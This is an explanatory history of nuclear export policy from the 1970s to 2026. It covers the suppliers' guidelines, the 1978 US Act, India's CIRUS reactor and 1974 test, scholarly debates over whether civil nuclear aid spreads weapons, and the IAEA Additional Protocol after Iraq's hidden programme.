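### Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan

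Buyers could choose among several sellers, so they could ask for more than a reactor. Three deals in the mid-1970s alarmed the US government because they included reprocessing or enrichment plants.

In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy at least two power reactors, as well as enrichment and reprocessing technology, from West Germany in a contract potentially worth $4 billion. GAO found that the closed order book had strongly influenced Brazil, which doubted that American fuel would arrive and wanted its own nuclear industry. The United States, which would export almost no enrichment technology, protested. In June 1977 West Germany announced that it would make no more sales of this kind but would fulfil the Brazilian contract.

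South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant under pressure from the United States and Canada. President Park Chung-hee had begun seeking at least the option of a bomb after 1969, when President Richard Nixon told Asian allies to do more for their own defence. Park's government approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for the reprocessing plant. Gheorghe recounts from American cables that officials in Washington first suggested a reprocessing centre shared by several countries, but lost interest when they realised that this gave Seoul another offer to bargain with. They turned to the sellers instead. France agreed to withdraw if somebody compensated it, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States told Seoul that it would stop funding the reactors it had already sold and end all nuclear trade. South Korea started to back down in January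 1976, and the French sale was cancelled that year.

In 1976 France signed a contract to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant. The United States objected that Pakistan had too few reactors to need one. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a study based on British archives, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the contract. But that October GAO reported that France still officially stood by the contract, though it seemed to be delaying the plans for the plant. France had also barred further sales of such plants.

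American pressure was most effective on South Korea, where Washington had influence over both the buyer and the two sellers. It was less effective on Brazil, which had found another source of reactors and technology in West Germany, and the West Germans were unwilling to break a signed contract.

France and West Germany competed by offering plants that the United States would not sell, usually without dropping inspections. France pointed out that it had considerably tightened the safeguards on the Pakistani plant. But suppliers could also offer weaker inspection terms. In 1978 Romania turned down an American offer of hot cells, the shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium, and bought French ones that were cheaper and came with less intrusive inspections.

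The United States also lost some reactor sales because of its conditions. Iran refused to give Washington a veto over sending used fuel for reprocessing, and placed its six orders with French and West German companies. But Spain chose some German reactors because the financing was better, and General Electric lost a South African order after its consortium with a European firm broke up. GAO could not determine how many sales were lost because of the conditions.

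### The London talks and their guidelines

India's nuclear test of May 1974, which relied on imported technology, led Secretary of State Henry Kissinger to bring the main suppliers together. The United States invited Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union to confidential talks, which began in London in 1975. The United States needed a new group because France had not signed the NPT and would not accept rules tied to it. This ruled out the existing forum, the Zangger Committee, where NPT members listed the equipment whose export required safeguards under the treaty.

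The seven governments agreed quickly on most points. By January 1976 each had told the others that it would follow common guidelines when selling to countries without nuclear weapons:

- The buyer's government must promise not to use the supplies for any nuclear explosion, including one it calls peaceful.
- The IAEA must safeguard the supplied items.
- The buyer must protect them against theft.
- An enrichment plant may not produce uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.
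- The buyer must accept conditions on passing the supplies, or anything derived from them, to another country.
- Suppliers should show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

The restraint clause was weaker than a ban. Each government applied the guidelines through its own export laws, with no common penalties. The group grew to fifteen members, including East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978. Members had hesitated to publish them because they expected developing countries to call the group a cartel. But press leaks left them little choice, and companies needed to see the rules in order to follow them.

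The largest omission was that suppliers did not have to require comprehensive safeguards as a condition of sale, so a buyer could still keep inspectors out of plants it built itself. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials thought that four of the seven suppliers wanted this requirement and that two more would accept it if France did.

France refused to make comprehensive safeguards a condition of nuclear sales. It regarded the NPT as discriminatory, and after decades of insisting on its independence it did not want an export-control body like CoCom, through which the Western allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. One British proposal was "contamination", under which a buyer's own plant would come under safeguards if safeguarded uranium passed through it. The British hoped France would dislike this almost as much as the original demand and accept a compromise that required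 comprehensive safeguards only for sales of sensitive plants. France approved the guidelines in November 1975 without a requirement for comprehensive safeguards.

### Fourteen years without a full meeting

President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared about reprocessing more than about export rules. He gave up commercial reprocessing at home and wanted other countries to do the same. To persuade them, he launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study that eventually included 66 countries. The study ended in February 1980 and concluded that no technical change could make misuse of the fuel cycle impossible. It also rejected Carter's view that reprocessing was more dangerous than the alternatives.

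The study had given governments a reason to postpone the argument about comprehensive safeguards, as Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, told Stewart. France saw little to gain from further supplier meetings and feared the reaction of developing countries. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue, but the full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

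The guidelines covered equipment designed for nuclear use but not "dual-use" goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, and Pakistan benefited from this gap. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be buying inverters, devices that control the frequency of an electricity supply. Factories and lifts use them, and the high-frequency kind can drive centrifuges. Britain decided to control their export only in October 1978, and Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Britain then had to approach other governments one at a time, beginning with the five whose companies it believed made inverters.

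Stewart thinks the suppliers' group would probably have become the main forum for controlling such goods if it had kept meeting. The group might not have stopped Pakistan, which already had Urenco's centrifuge designs and contacts among that company's suppliers. But a joint list would have spared Britain two years of uncertainty over whether to act alone and lose the trade to a competitor.

### The Act of 1978 and Euratom's refusal

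Congress would not wait for the other suppliers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which became law on 10 March 1978, gave existing customers two years to adjust. After that, a country without nuclear weapons could receive American reactors or fuel only if the IAEA was safeguarding all its nuclear activities at the time of the export. This condition was somewhat easier to meet than that of the NPT, which requires a lasting commitment.

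The Act rewrote section 123 for new agreements. Partners now had to accept comprehensive safeguards for as long as American supply continued. The United States could demand its material back after a nuclear test. It could also veto the reprocessing of American fuel and of any other fuel the partner had used in an American reactor. The president had to try to renegotiate the old agreements on these terms, but the Act set no deadline.

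The United States had agreements with 25 countries, Euratom and the IAEA, but by early 1981 it had revised only those with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA. Officials had started with the partners most likely to agree, so these revisions are a poor measure of the Act's influence. Another 17 countries still had unrevised agreements, but 12 of them already had comprehensive safeguards. The new export condition therefore mattered mainly to the other five: Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa and Spain.

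Euratom and the United States disagreed over reprocessing. Their agreements, made between 1958 and 1960, did not give the United States a veto over all reprocessing of American fuel, and France, Britain and West Germany had invested heavily in the technology. The Act offered Euratom a two-year exemption if it agreed within a month to renegotiate. Euratom declined, and American exports to it stopped.

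In July 1978 the Europeans offered to "discuss" the agreements, provided that reprocessing waited for the results of Carter's study. The United States accepted, and exports resumed. The study then concluded in favour of reprocessing. In 1980 and 1981 the president extended the exemption by a year each time, although Euratom had still not begun what it would call negotiations. American officials told GAO that the ban had not helped. Countries that were building their own enrichment plants no longer had much to fear from a threat to withhold fuel, and the United States was not prepared to maintain that threat against its allies.

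Some buyers took precautions. South Korea bought four more American reactors but insisted on a clause that let it cancel if the United States was late with the export licences. Argentina ordered a West German reactor that ran on natural uranium. According to the US Department of Commerce, it did so to avoid trouble over enriched fuel.

### The Tarapur fuel dispute

India had more to lose. Under the 1963 agreement it had accepted inspection at its Tarapur power station in exchange for American fuel. The Act made that fuel conditional on inspection of India's other plants as well, including those that had served its weapons research.

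India refused to accept comprehensive safeguards. It argued that Washington would be unilaterally breaking the 1963 agreement, and that it was discriminatory to demand such safeguards only from countries without nuclear weapons. The dispute divided the American government, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the president and Congress all had a say in export licences, but some shipments went ahead.

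The threat was also risky for Washington because the inspectors' rights depended on the fuel, so a cut-off could have given India grounds to claim that its own obligations had lapsed. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead and that IAEA safeguards at Tarapur would continue. The agreement preserved the inspections the United States had obtained in 1963 but gave it no further concessions.

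Fifteen years after the original deal, the United States had little power to change the terms through its fuel supply, because another supplier could take over and India had built most of what it needed itself.

### Why the suppliers agreed in 1992

At the 1980 NPT review conference, the United States tried and failed to get comprehensive safeguards endorsed as a condition of supply. Canada had applied a similar rule to its uranium since 1977, and West Germany later adopted one. By the early 1990s most members of the suppliers' group had some version of the rule, but British officials complained that the terms varied and that governments applied them unevenly.

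France had been the main obstacle, but it changed its policy in 1991. In March it told other governments it was ready to accept the condition, and in June it announced that it would join the NPT, which it did on 3 August 1992. The end of the Cold War had made its old independent policy less useful. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War gave every supplier a reason to act, and many of their companies had sold to Iraq.

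The group met in The Hague in March 1991. At its next meeting, in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992, it made comprehensive safeguards a condition of significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Members could still honour existing contracts and make exceptions for safety. They also agreed to control dual-use goods, using a list that a working group had drawn up over four meetings. They could not agree on anything firmer than "restraint" for enrichment and reprocessing plants.

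The 1978 Act set a standard that other governments adopted one by one, but the condition became general only when France dropped its objection. France had its own reactors and enrichment plant and little need of American supply. The American share of the market had also been falling for almost twenty years, so it is hard to credit this result to that share.

### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

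Gheorghe offers the fullest argument that competition among suppliers spreads nuclear weapons. Sellers who fear losing a customer cut prices, add sensitive technology and relax their conditions, and buyers encourage this by playing them off against each other. In her illustration, a buyer with ten possible suppliers who sets four of them bidding at a time can choose among 210 combinations:

10! ÷ (4! × 6!) = 210

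With five suppliers there would be only five. The calculation exaggerates the difference, because many of the offers would be alike, but it shows why a new seller helps a determined buyer.

The great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", want to prevent this. Their best tool is a cartel whose members refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants and insist on the same safeguards. Whether they can form one depends on how many great powers there are and how bitterly they compete. A single dominant power can discipline the suppliers most easily. Two can do it if their rivalry is mild, and several hostile powers will find it hardest.

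| Period | Great powers | Nuclear market | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | Competitive | 7 |
| 1975 to 1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | Regulated by the suppliers' group | 2 |
| 1991 to 2014 | The United States alone | Tightly controlled | 1, while South Africa gave up its weapons |

Gheorghe identified the supplier of every research reactor, power reactor, enrichment plant and reprocessing plant in the world, about 1,700 in all. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, as the theory predicts. Three case studies examine how buyers bargained with suppliers. India played Western suppliers and the Soviet Union against each other before 1974. South Korea began its search just as the suppliers were starting to cooperate, and lost its deal for a French plant. Romania played Western sellers against each other until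 1978, and then faced a closing market. Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* extends the argument to China and Israel, which benefited from the early competition, and to Brazil and Iraq, which came too late to benefit.

Sales did decline, but the count of nuclear-armed states is weaker evidence than it looks. The seven early states include the United States and Britain, which Gheorghe does not list among the countries the market helped. Excluding those two, a new nuclear-armed state appeared about every six years before 1975 and about every eight years from 1975 to 1990. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

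Stewart's findings also count against part of the theory. Gheorghe describes the suppliers' group as a highly effective cartel from 1975, yet it did not meet for most of the period. Her data cover whole plants but not components, and Pakistan equipped its enrichment programme by buying components. Brazil kept its German contract. Romania bought its hot cells after the guidelines were in force, and its scientists used them to extract plutonium in 1985. Romania's programme ended after the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989, so the change of government may explain its end as much as a shortage of suppliers does.

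Early (2020) proposes two other explanations for the decline. One is the growth of treaties and norms, beginning with the NPT, which would have discouraged weapons programmes whatever the balance of power. The other is that suppliers did not understand in the 1950s which technologies were dangerous to share, but did after India's test. Early thinks the real test of the theory will be whether sales of sensitive plants rise or stay low if several great powers compete again.

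Choi (2012), in *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, disputes that monopoly leads to strict safeguards. He compared three cases and found the strictest conditions where competition was moderate, in South Korea, because American and Canadian officials could agree on terms and hold France to them. Canada and the United States competed hard to supply India and relaxed their safeguards. The Soviet Union had almost no competition in North Korea and paid little attention to the risk of proliferation. Three cases cannot settle the matter, but if Choi is right, a dominant supplier will not necessarily impose strict rules, and the United States may have lost less influence over safeguards than its falling sales suggest.

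The idea of a supplier cartel was already familiar in the 1970s. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, an article in *Foreign Policy*, argued that monopoly had never been an option, even for the United States. A cartel could still make it more expensive for a country to develop weapons independently, but it might also push some countries to try.

### Miller's evidence on American sanctions

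Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discussed in a roundtable, looks at the buyers and argues that American threats of sanctions stopped many weapons programmes from the mid-1970s on. In Miller's account, a threat works only if it is credible and the country depends heavily on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. A threat is credible if Congress has written it into law or the United States has already punished another country.

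Earlier research had tended to find that sanctions fail. Miller argues that their successes are hard to see. If ten governments consider building a bomb, eight might drop the idea because they expect sanctions, while two go ahead and persist despite being punished. Sanctions would then have been imposed twice and failed both times, although the policy worked on eight of the ten governments. Miller tests the argument with statistics and with case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran.

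The reviewers mostly accept that the threats worked, but they dispute how much other factors contributed. Andrew Coe, who developed the collusion theory of the NPT with Jane Vaynman, says the book neglects the Soviet Union's part. Julia Macdonald points out that the suppliers' group appeared in the same years as the sanctions laws, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. South Korea, for example, faced a threat to its American reactors while its French and Canadian suppliers were backing away.

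South Korea and Taiwan still needed American protection after the United States stopped selling most of the world's reactors and fuel, so Washington kept the kind of leverage Miller describes. But it was not always willing to carry out the threat. Amendments to the foreign aid law in 1975 and 1976 required the government to cut off aid to countries that imported reprocessing technology or unsafeguarded enrichment technology, and in April 1979 Washington announced that it would phase out aid to Pakistan. After Soviet troops invaded neighbouring Afghanistan that December, the United States again offered Pakistan military and economic aid, although the country's enrichment programme continued.

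## After India's 1974 test: did sharing nuclear technology spread the bomb?

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground. The plutonium came from a Canadian research reactor that used American heavy water, and India had promised both suppliers to use their help only for peaceful purposes. American officials had heard warnings in 1955 that peaceful nuclear help could be used to make weapons, but the test convinced many more people of the danger, and stricter export rules followed. Scholars still disagree about whether India was an exception or programmes like Atoms for Peace generally helped spread nuclear weapons.

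### The CIRUS reactor and the peaceful-use pledge

Canada and India signed the reactor agreement on 28 April 1956. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the text, Canada would pay the external costs of designing, manufacturing and installing the reactor, and train Indian staff. India would provide the site, labour and local materials. The agreement limited the reactor to peaceful purposes.

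The CIRUS reactor used natural uranium as fuel, so it needed heavy water to slow its neutrons. Minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission record a decision to sell India 11 short tons of heavy water at $28 a pound, in addition to 10 short tons already approved. At that price, all 21 short tons (about 19 tonnes) would have cost roughly $1.2 million. India promised to use the water to research and use atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". No international inspectors checked the reactor, which began operating in 1960.

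In 1964 a State Department report said that India was changing its reactor fuel as often as every six months, according to IBTimes UK. Fuel that spends only a short time in a reactor produces the plutonium best suited to weapons. In 1968 Canadian experts who had visited the site told American diplomats that some of the fuel was suitable for making weapons-grade plutonium, according to a declassified telegram described by Firstpost. They thought India could make up to 12 kg a year, slightly more than the earlier estimate of about 10 kg.

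In October 1970 the State Department warned India that nobody could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, and that a test would be incompatible with the two countries' agreements. But in March 1972, according to the Wilson Center (1972), American officials had still not decided how to respond to a test. Any punishment would depend on whether India had broken an agreement. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reports that an American post-mortem criticised the intelligence agencies for "waffling judgments" and for not following up leads.

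About 75 scientists and engineers designed and built the device, which was similar to the Nagasaki bomb but simpler. Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* gives an official yield of 12 kilotons and a more likely yield of about 8. The device was not a weapon an aircraft could deliver.

### What the pledge forbade

On the day of the test, Schneider (1974) told the American ambassador in a cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, that India did not accept the American reading of the 1956 pledge and insisted it was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. Schneider did not accuse Indian officials of lying, since they had said openly that they were studying peaceful explosions.

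The United States was right that peaceful nuclear explosives and bombs were the same devices, but it had not written a ban on explosions into the contract. American and Soviet weapons laboratories had also promoted "peaceful nuclear explosions." Abraham and Ramana argue that the leaders of India's atomic energy commission borrowed the term to disguise their move into weapons design. They add that the source of the plutonium gave India another reason to call the test peaceful.

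The United States later examined whether India had broken the contract. Decades afterwards, according to Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*, an American official told a Senate committee that a "conclusive answer was not possible". He said the reactor had also contained India's own heavy water and some from a third country.

How much of the American water remained is easier to estimate. An analysis in Foreign Policy (1986) reports that the designers expected CIRUS to lose only 0.3% of its heavy water a year. Over fourteen years the loss would be:

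19 tonnes × 0.003 × 14 ≈ 0.8 tonnes

On that estimate, about 18 tonnes of American water would still have been in the reactor in 1974, unless the operators had drained some of it or lost more than expected.

The low loss rate of heavy water also explains why the suppliers had so little leverage. A power station that runs on enriched uranium needs new fuel regularly, but CIRUS needed hardly any more heavy water and could burn Indian uranium. Regular inspections would have given the suppliers better evidence, but they already had strong signs of what India was doing. They lacked an explicit ban on explosions and a supply they could cut off.

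Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Andrew Coe suggests that American policy changed because the test exposed a gap in the existing rules. Nicholas Miller gives more weight to American fears that one new nuclear state would lead to others. Both explanations fit the controls that followed, but Coe's better explains why so many of them concerned exports.

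### What Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran received

Critics have also blamed Atoms for Peace for weapons programmes in four other countries. The United States supplied research reactors to all four and trained some of their scientists. The table, which draws partly on *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), shows that the most important technology for making bomb material generally came from elsewhere.

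| Country | Main help from others | Route to bomb material |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | A reactor and a reprocessing plant from France, from the late 1950s | Plutonium |
| Pakistan | A Canadian power reactor, Urenco's centrifuge designs, European components, and Chinese help that included highly enriched uranium | Mainly its own centrifuges at first |
| South Africa | French power reactors | Highly enriched uranium from its own plant |
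| Iran | A West German power reactor, left unfinished; Chinese technology; centrifuge designs from a Pakistani smuggling network | Enrichment, without producing a bomb |

Training is the hardest kind of help to assess, because scientists can use reactor physics in a civil or a military programme. Some of the relevant knowledge, including how to separate plutonium, had also been public since the 1955 Geneva conference.

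The danger from a research reactor depends on its size, its fuel and whether it is inspected. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, was not inspected, and was forty times as powerful as the 1-megawatt reactors that many American grants helped to buy.

By Choi's count, about 27 countries have tried to obtain enrichment or reprocessing technology, and nearly 80% of them imported at least the core components. Most of them did not build a bomb. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons.

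A civil programme can help a country build nuclear weapons even when a foreign supplier does not provide the crucial plant. South Africa's government justified its enrichment plant as part of its nuclear energy programme, and later used the plant to make uranium for weapons. Iran is a weaker example, because construction of its power reactor at Bushehr began in 1975 but had stopped by the time Iran started its weapons programme during its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

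### Three studies that found a danger

Individual cases cannot show whether assistance made weapons programmes more common overall, so political scientists have compared large numbers of countries. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Using statistical tests and case studies, he found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed. The link was strongest for countries that also faced security threats.

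Fuhrmann applies his claim to almost every form of help, including training scientists and supplying research reactors. He concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". He argues that civil help makes a bomb seem cheaper and more achievable, which gives a government with a dangerous neighbour a reason to try.

Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) reports the narrower finding that "sensitive" assistance, which includes enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs, increased the risk of proliferation. A reactor supplied without a reprocessing plant would count as civil assistance in Fuhrmann's study but not as sensitive assistance in Kroenig's.

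Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied technical aid from the IAEA to show that advanced nuclear states are not the only sources of help for a country interested in the bomb (Gartzke and Kroenig 2014). They found that countries that received the agency's aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. The IAEA, which inspected nuclear material, may therefore also have helped some governments learn how to make it.

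### Countries that want a bomb also seek help

All three findings face a selection problem. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors, training and fuel-cycle technology. Its agreements and its weapons programme may both result from that ambition, even if the help makes no difference.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries are interested in a bomb, and that a quarter of those 20 start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them. The other 80 never start one. Sixteen of the 20 interested countries sign a nuclear agreement, compared with 24 of the other 80.

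| | Countries | Weapons programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed an agreement | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Did not sign | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |

In this example, countries with agreements are six times as likely to start a weapons programme, although the agreements have no effect at all.

Researchers try to address this by comparing countries with similar rivals, alliances and industries, but they cannot measure a leader's private intentions. Fuhrmann's result about security threats could also mean either that a threatened government uses civil technology because it is available, as he argues, or that it sought the technology because it was threatened.

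### Miller's finding on energy programmes

Miller examined power reactors instead of agreements. The distinction matters because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

Miller's main test covers 1954 to 2000. Each observation is one country in one year, and he asks whether countries with power reactors were more likely to begin pursuing weapons the following year. He defines pursuit as serious steps, such as a cabinet-level decision or the development of technology used only for weapons. The counts in the table are calculated from his percentages.

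| Measure of an energy programme | Weapons programmes begun with one | Weapons programmes begun without one |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 1 in 592 country-years (0.17%) | 14 in 5,606 (0.25%) |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 4 in 780 country-years (0.51%) | 11 in 5,418 (0.20%) |

On the second measure, countries with energy programmes look two and a half times as likely to seek a bomb. But the difference depends on four cases, including Iran, whose reactor project was dormant at the time. When Miller leaves Iran out of a simple version of the analysis, the result is no longer close to statistical significance.

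Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have both power reactors and the means to make weapons. After accounting for this, Miller estimates that having a reactor in operation or under construction raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40%, but chance could easily explain this result. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by seven. If the annual risk of starting a programme were 0.2%, a 40% increase would raise the twenty-year risk from about 4% to 5.5%.

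None of Miller's nine main models shows a clear link between having a nuclear energy programme and starting a weapons programme. In seven of them, countries with energy programmes had slightly lower odds of seeking weapons. The data include only fifteen new weapons programmes, so they cannot rule out a modest danger, but the results are evidence against the belief that power reactors commonly lead to bombs. By Miller's count, 28 countries had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons.

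He also asked whether energy programmes helped countries that were already trying to build a bomb. Four of the nine countries with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. This comparison is fragile, because counting North Korea as having an energy programme would change the success rates from about 44% and 38% to 50% and about 29%.

Miller argues that a civil nuclear programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. It gives foreign intelligence agencies visible sites and purchases to watch. In 60 declassified American assessments of countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated 15% of the programmes in countries with power reactors and 52% of those in countries without them. They also overestimated programmes much more often in countries with reactors, so they were more alarmed about those countries but not much more accurate. Countries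 seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of the years when they had a nuclear energy programme and 9% of the years when they did not.

The study does not rule out that Atoms for Peace as a whole helped spread the bomb, because Miller deliberately excludes research reactors from his definition of an energy programme, and India made the plutonium for its first bomb in one. His results and Fuhrmann's can therefore both be right. Miller suggests that agreements and technical aid may increase the risk while power programmes do not, since a government with a large power programme has much more to lose.

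### Which findings survive the selection problem

Fuhrmann's broad result is the easiest to question, because signing an agreement may show only that a government was interested in nuclear technology. Brown and Kaplow's result is also open to question, because governments choose which projects to propose to the IAEA, and one that wanted a bomb would have reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle.

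Kroenig's narrower claim is better supported. Governments that want the bomb do seek reprocessing plants, but a plant also gives them a capability they need and may not be able to build quickly. French help gave Israel a way to produce and separate plutonium, while South Korea lost its French plant and had no ready replacement. Such help is not always necessary, since South Africa made its own bomb material.

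The selection problem strengthens Miller's result on power reactors. If countries that want bombs are more eager to build reactors, reactors should look more dangerous than they are, yet he finds no clear link between reactors and the spread of weapons. The bias could run the other way if suppliers refused reactors to the riskiest buyers. Miller looked for such cases and found that outside pressure had prevented construction only in Libya, which had already begun a weapons programme.

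### How supply could restrain a buyer

Rebecca Gibbons argues that supplying nuclear technology can restrain the countries that buy it, and Miller's account of Sweden shows how this might happen. In the late 1940s Swedish officials planned a civil programme that would also lay the foundations for a bomb. By the early 1960s their power reactors depended on American heavy water, and using those reactors for weapons would have gone against the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. Sweden also had too few reactors to justify a reprocessing plant on civil grounds.

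In 1963 officials in the Swedish energy programme concluded that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States kept the price of the fuel low, partly to encourage this choice. The fuel came with inspections, and the reactors would produce plutonium that was less suited to weapons. Sweden had other reasons to give up on building a bomb, but its civil programme had made building one harder.

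Taiwan became dependent in a similar way. At a meeting in 1977, most officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands about its nuclear programme. They expected nuclear power to provide half of Taiwan's electricity before long, and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan also relied on American military protection, so fuel was only part of the pressure. Miller calls these easy cases for his argument because both countries were friendly with the United States.

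### What if Washington had refused?

An American refusal to share nuclear technology would have made little difference to Israel's main weapons project, which relied on France. Pakistan's centrifuges and South Africa's enrichment plant did not depend on American exports either. Iran could buy power reactors from West Germany and France instead.

Canada had agreed to supply India's CIRUS reactor, but the reactor could not run without heavy water. India began making its own in 1962, and its plant at Nangal later produced 10 to 12 tonnes in a typical year, according to Foreign Policy. At that rate, it could have filled CIRUS in about two years. If India had found no other supplier, an American refusal to supply heavy water might have delayed the reactor from 1960 to about 1964, still ten years before the test. Norway was also selling heavy water without controls.

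Refusing to supply heavy water would have been more effective against larger reactors. A power reactor at Madras needed 250 tonnes of it, thirteen times as much as CIRUS, and India's plants never produced more than 50 tonnes in a year before 1984. Suppliers could slow India down when they all insisted on conditions. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* reports that India left a completed reactor at Madras idle for two years in the early 1980s because imported water would have come with a peaceful-use restriction.

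American supply also brought some inspections that India could have avoided by buying elsewhere. According to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, France had offered India power reactors without safeguards. India chose American reactors for Tarapur in 1963, with partial safeguards, because the United States offered a favourable loan. If the United States had refused to sell, India might have bought the French reactors instead.

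These comparisons assume that the other suppliers would have behaved the same way without Atoms for Peace, which is uncertain. The Soviet Union announced its aid programme in 1955, after Eisenhower's offer, and competition between the two governments gave both a reason to be generous. Without the American offer, some of the others might have come later or not at all.

Washington could also have made inspection a condition of selling the heavy water, rather than refusing the sale or relying on trust. Canada was already asking for safeguards on its fuel for the same reactor. A joint demand might have persuaded India to accept inspectors, as it later did at Tarapur. India might instead have turned to Moscow or waited for its own heavy water.

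## 1991 to 2026: stronger inspections, a smaller American share and the Saudi agreement

In 1991 inspectors in Iraq uncovered a large nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA had missed during years of regular visits. The discovery led to the strictest inspection rules the agency has ever had. By then, American companies had lost most of the reactor market. In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require those inspection rules.

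### What Iraq hid from its inspectors

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. About twice a year, IAEA inspectors went to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the highly enriched fuel of two research reactors, and they always found it in place. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors did not enter those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

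After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up any weapons programme and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks driving away with parts of calutrons while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. A calutron enriches uranium by sending charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. The United States had used calutrons to make the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them as inefficient and published much of the technology. Iraq was installing them at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a second plant. It also had a centrifuge project and a site for weapons design. Before the war it had made only small amounts of low enriched uranium.

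Iraqi officials admitted in 1995 that they had also planned to make a bomb from the fuel the inspectors were checking. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government ordered a crash programme to extract the uranium and build one bomb within months. Inspectors visited that November and found nothing missing, because the Iraqis had not yet started processing the fuel. The Gulf War bombing in January 1991 ended the attempt.

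The 1971 model agreement had two weaknesses. Inspections covered only declared material, so inspectors had no access to the calutrons. Visits were also six months apart, which gave a prepared government enough time to use declared fuel before anyone noticed. More frequent visits could fix the second problem, but the agency needed new powers to fix the first.

### What the Additional Protocol added

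In 1992 the IAEA's Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections at undeclared places. The next year North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites thought to hold reprocessing waste and announced that it would leave the NPT. Governments then spent several years negotiating wider powers for the agency, and in May 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, describes the United States as instrumental in negotiating the protocol.

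A country with an Additional Protocol has to tell the IAEA about parts of its nuclear industry where there is no nuclear material to count. These include fuel-cycle research, workshops that make centrifuges, uranium mines and relevant imports. Inspectors can visit such places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also ask for "complementary access" to an undeclared location if they find inconsistencies in what the country has declared. They can wipe surfaces with cotton cloth to collect particles that show whether uranium has been enriched there.

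These powers would have made Iraq's programme much harder to hide. Inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the neighbouring buildings at short notice. But they would have needed a reason to visit Tarmiya, and the government could still have refused. Under the protocol, a refusal becomes evidence much earlier than it did under the old rules.

The protocol is voluntary because the NPT requires only comprehensive safeguards. According to IAEA figures cited by the Arms Control Association, 144 states and Euratom have brought protocols into force. Those states include India and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which have their own versions. The protocol therefore covers about 138, or three-quarters, of the roughly 185 NPT members without nuclear weapons. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are among those without a protocol in force.

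### Why American promotion worked on some countries

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argues that most countries adhere to non-proliferation agreements largely because of decades of American effort. In her account, American success depends on how closely a government is tied to the American-led order and on how hard Washington tries. A close partner may need only a diplomatic request, while others hold out for inducements or give way only under pressure from senior officials. Washington does not always think the result is worth the effort.

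Countries' decisions on the Additional Protocol broadly follow their alliances with the United States. Japan, which depends on the United States for its defence, brought a protocol into force in December 1999. Egypt has refused one, objecting to further obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT. Indonesia is harder to explain by alliance alone, since it was a leading non-aligned country and adopted the protocol a few months before Japan. The United States signed its own protocol in 1998 but did not bring it into force until 2009, and in the meantime its diplomats were asking other governments to bring theirs into force.

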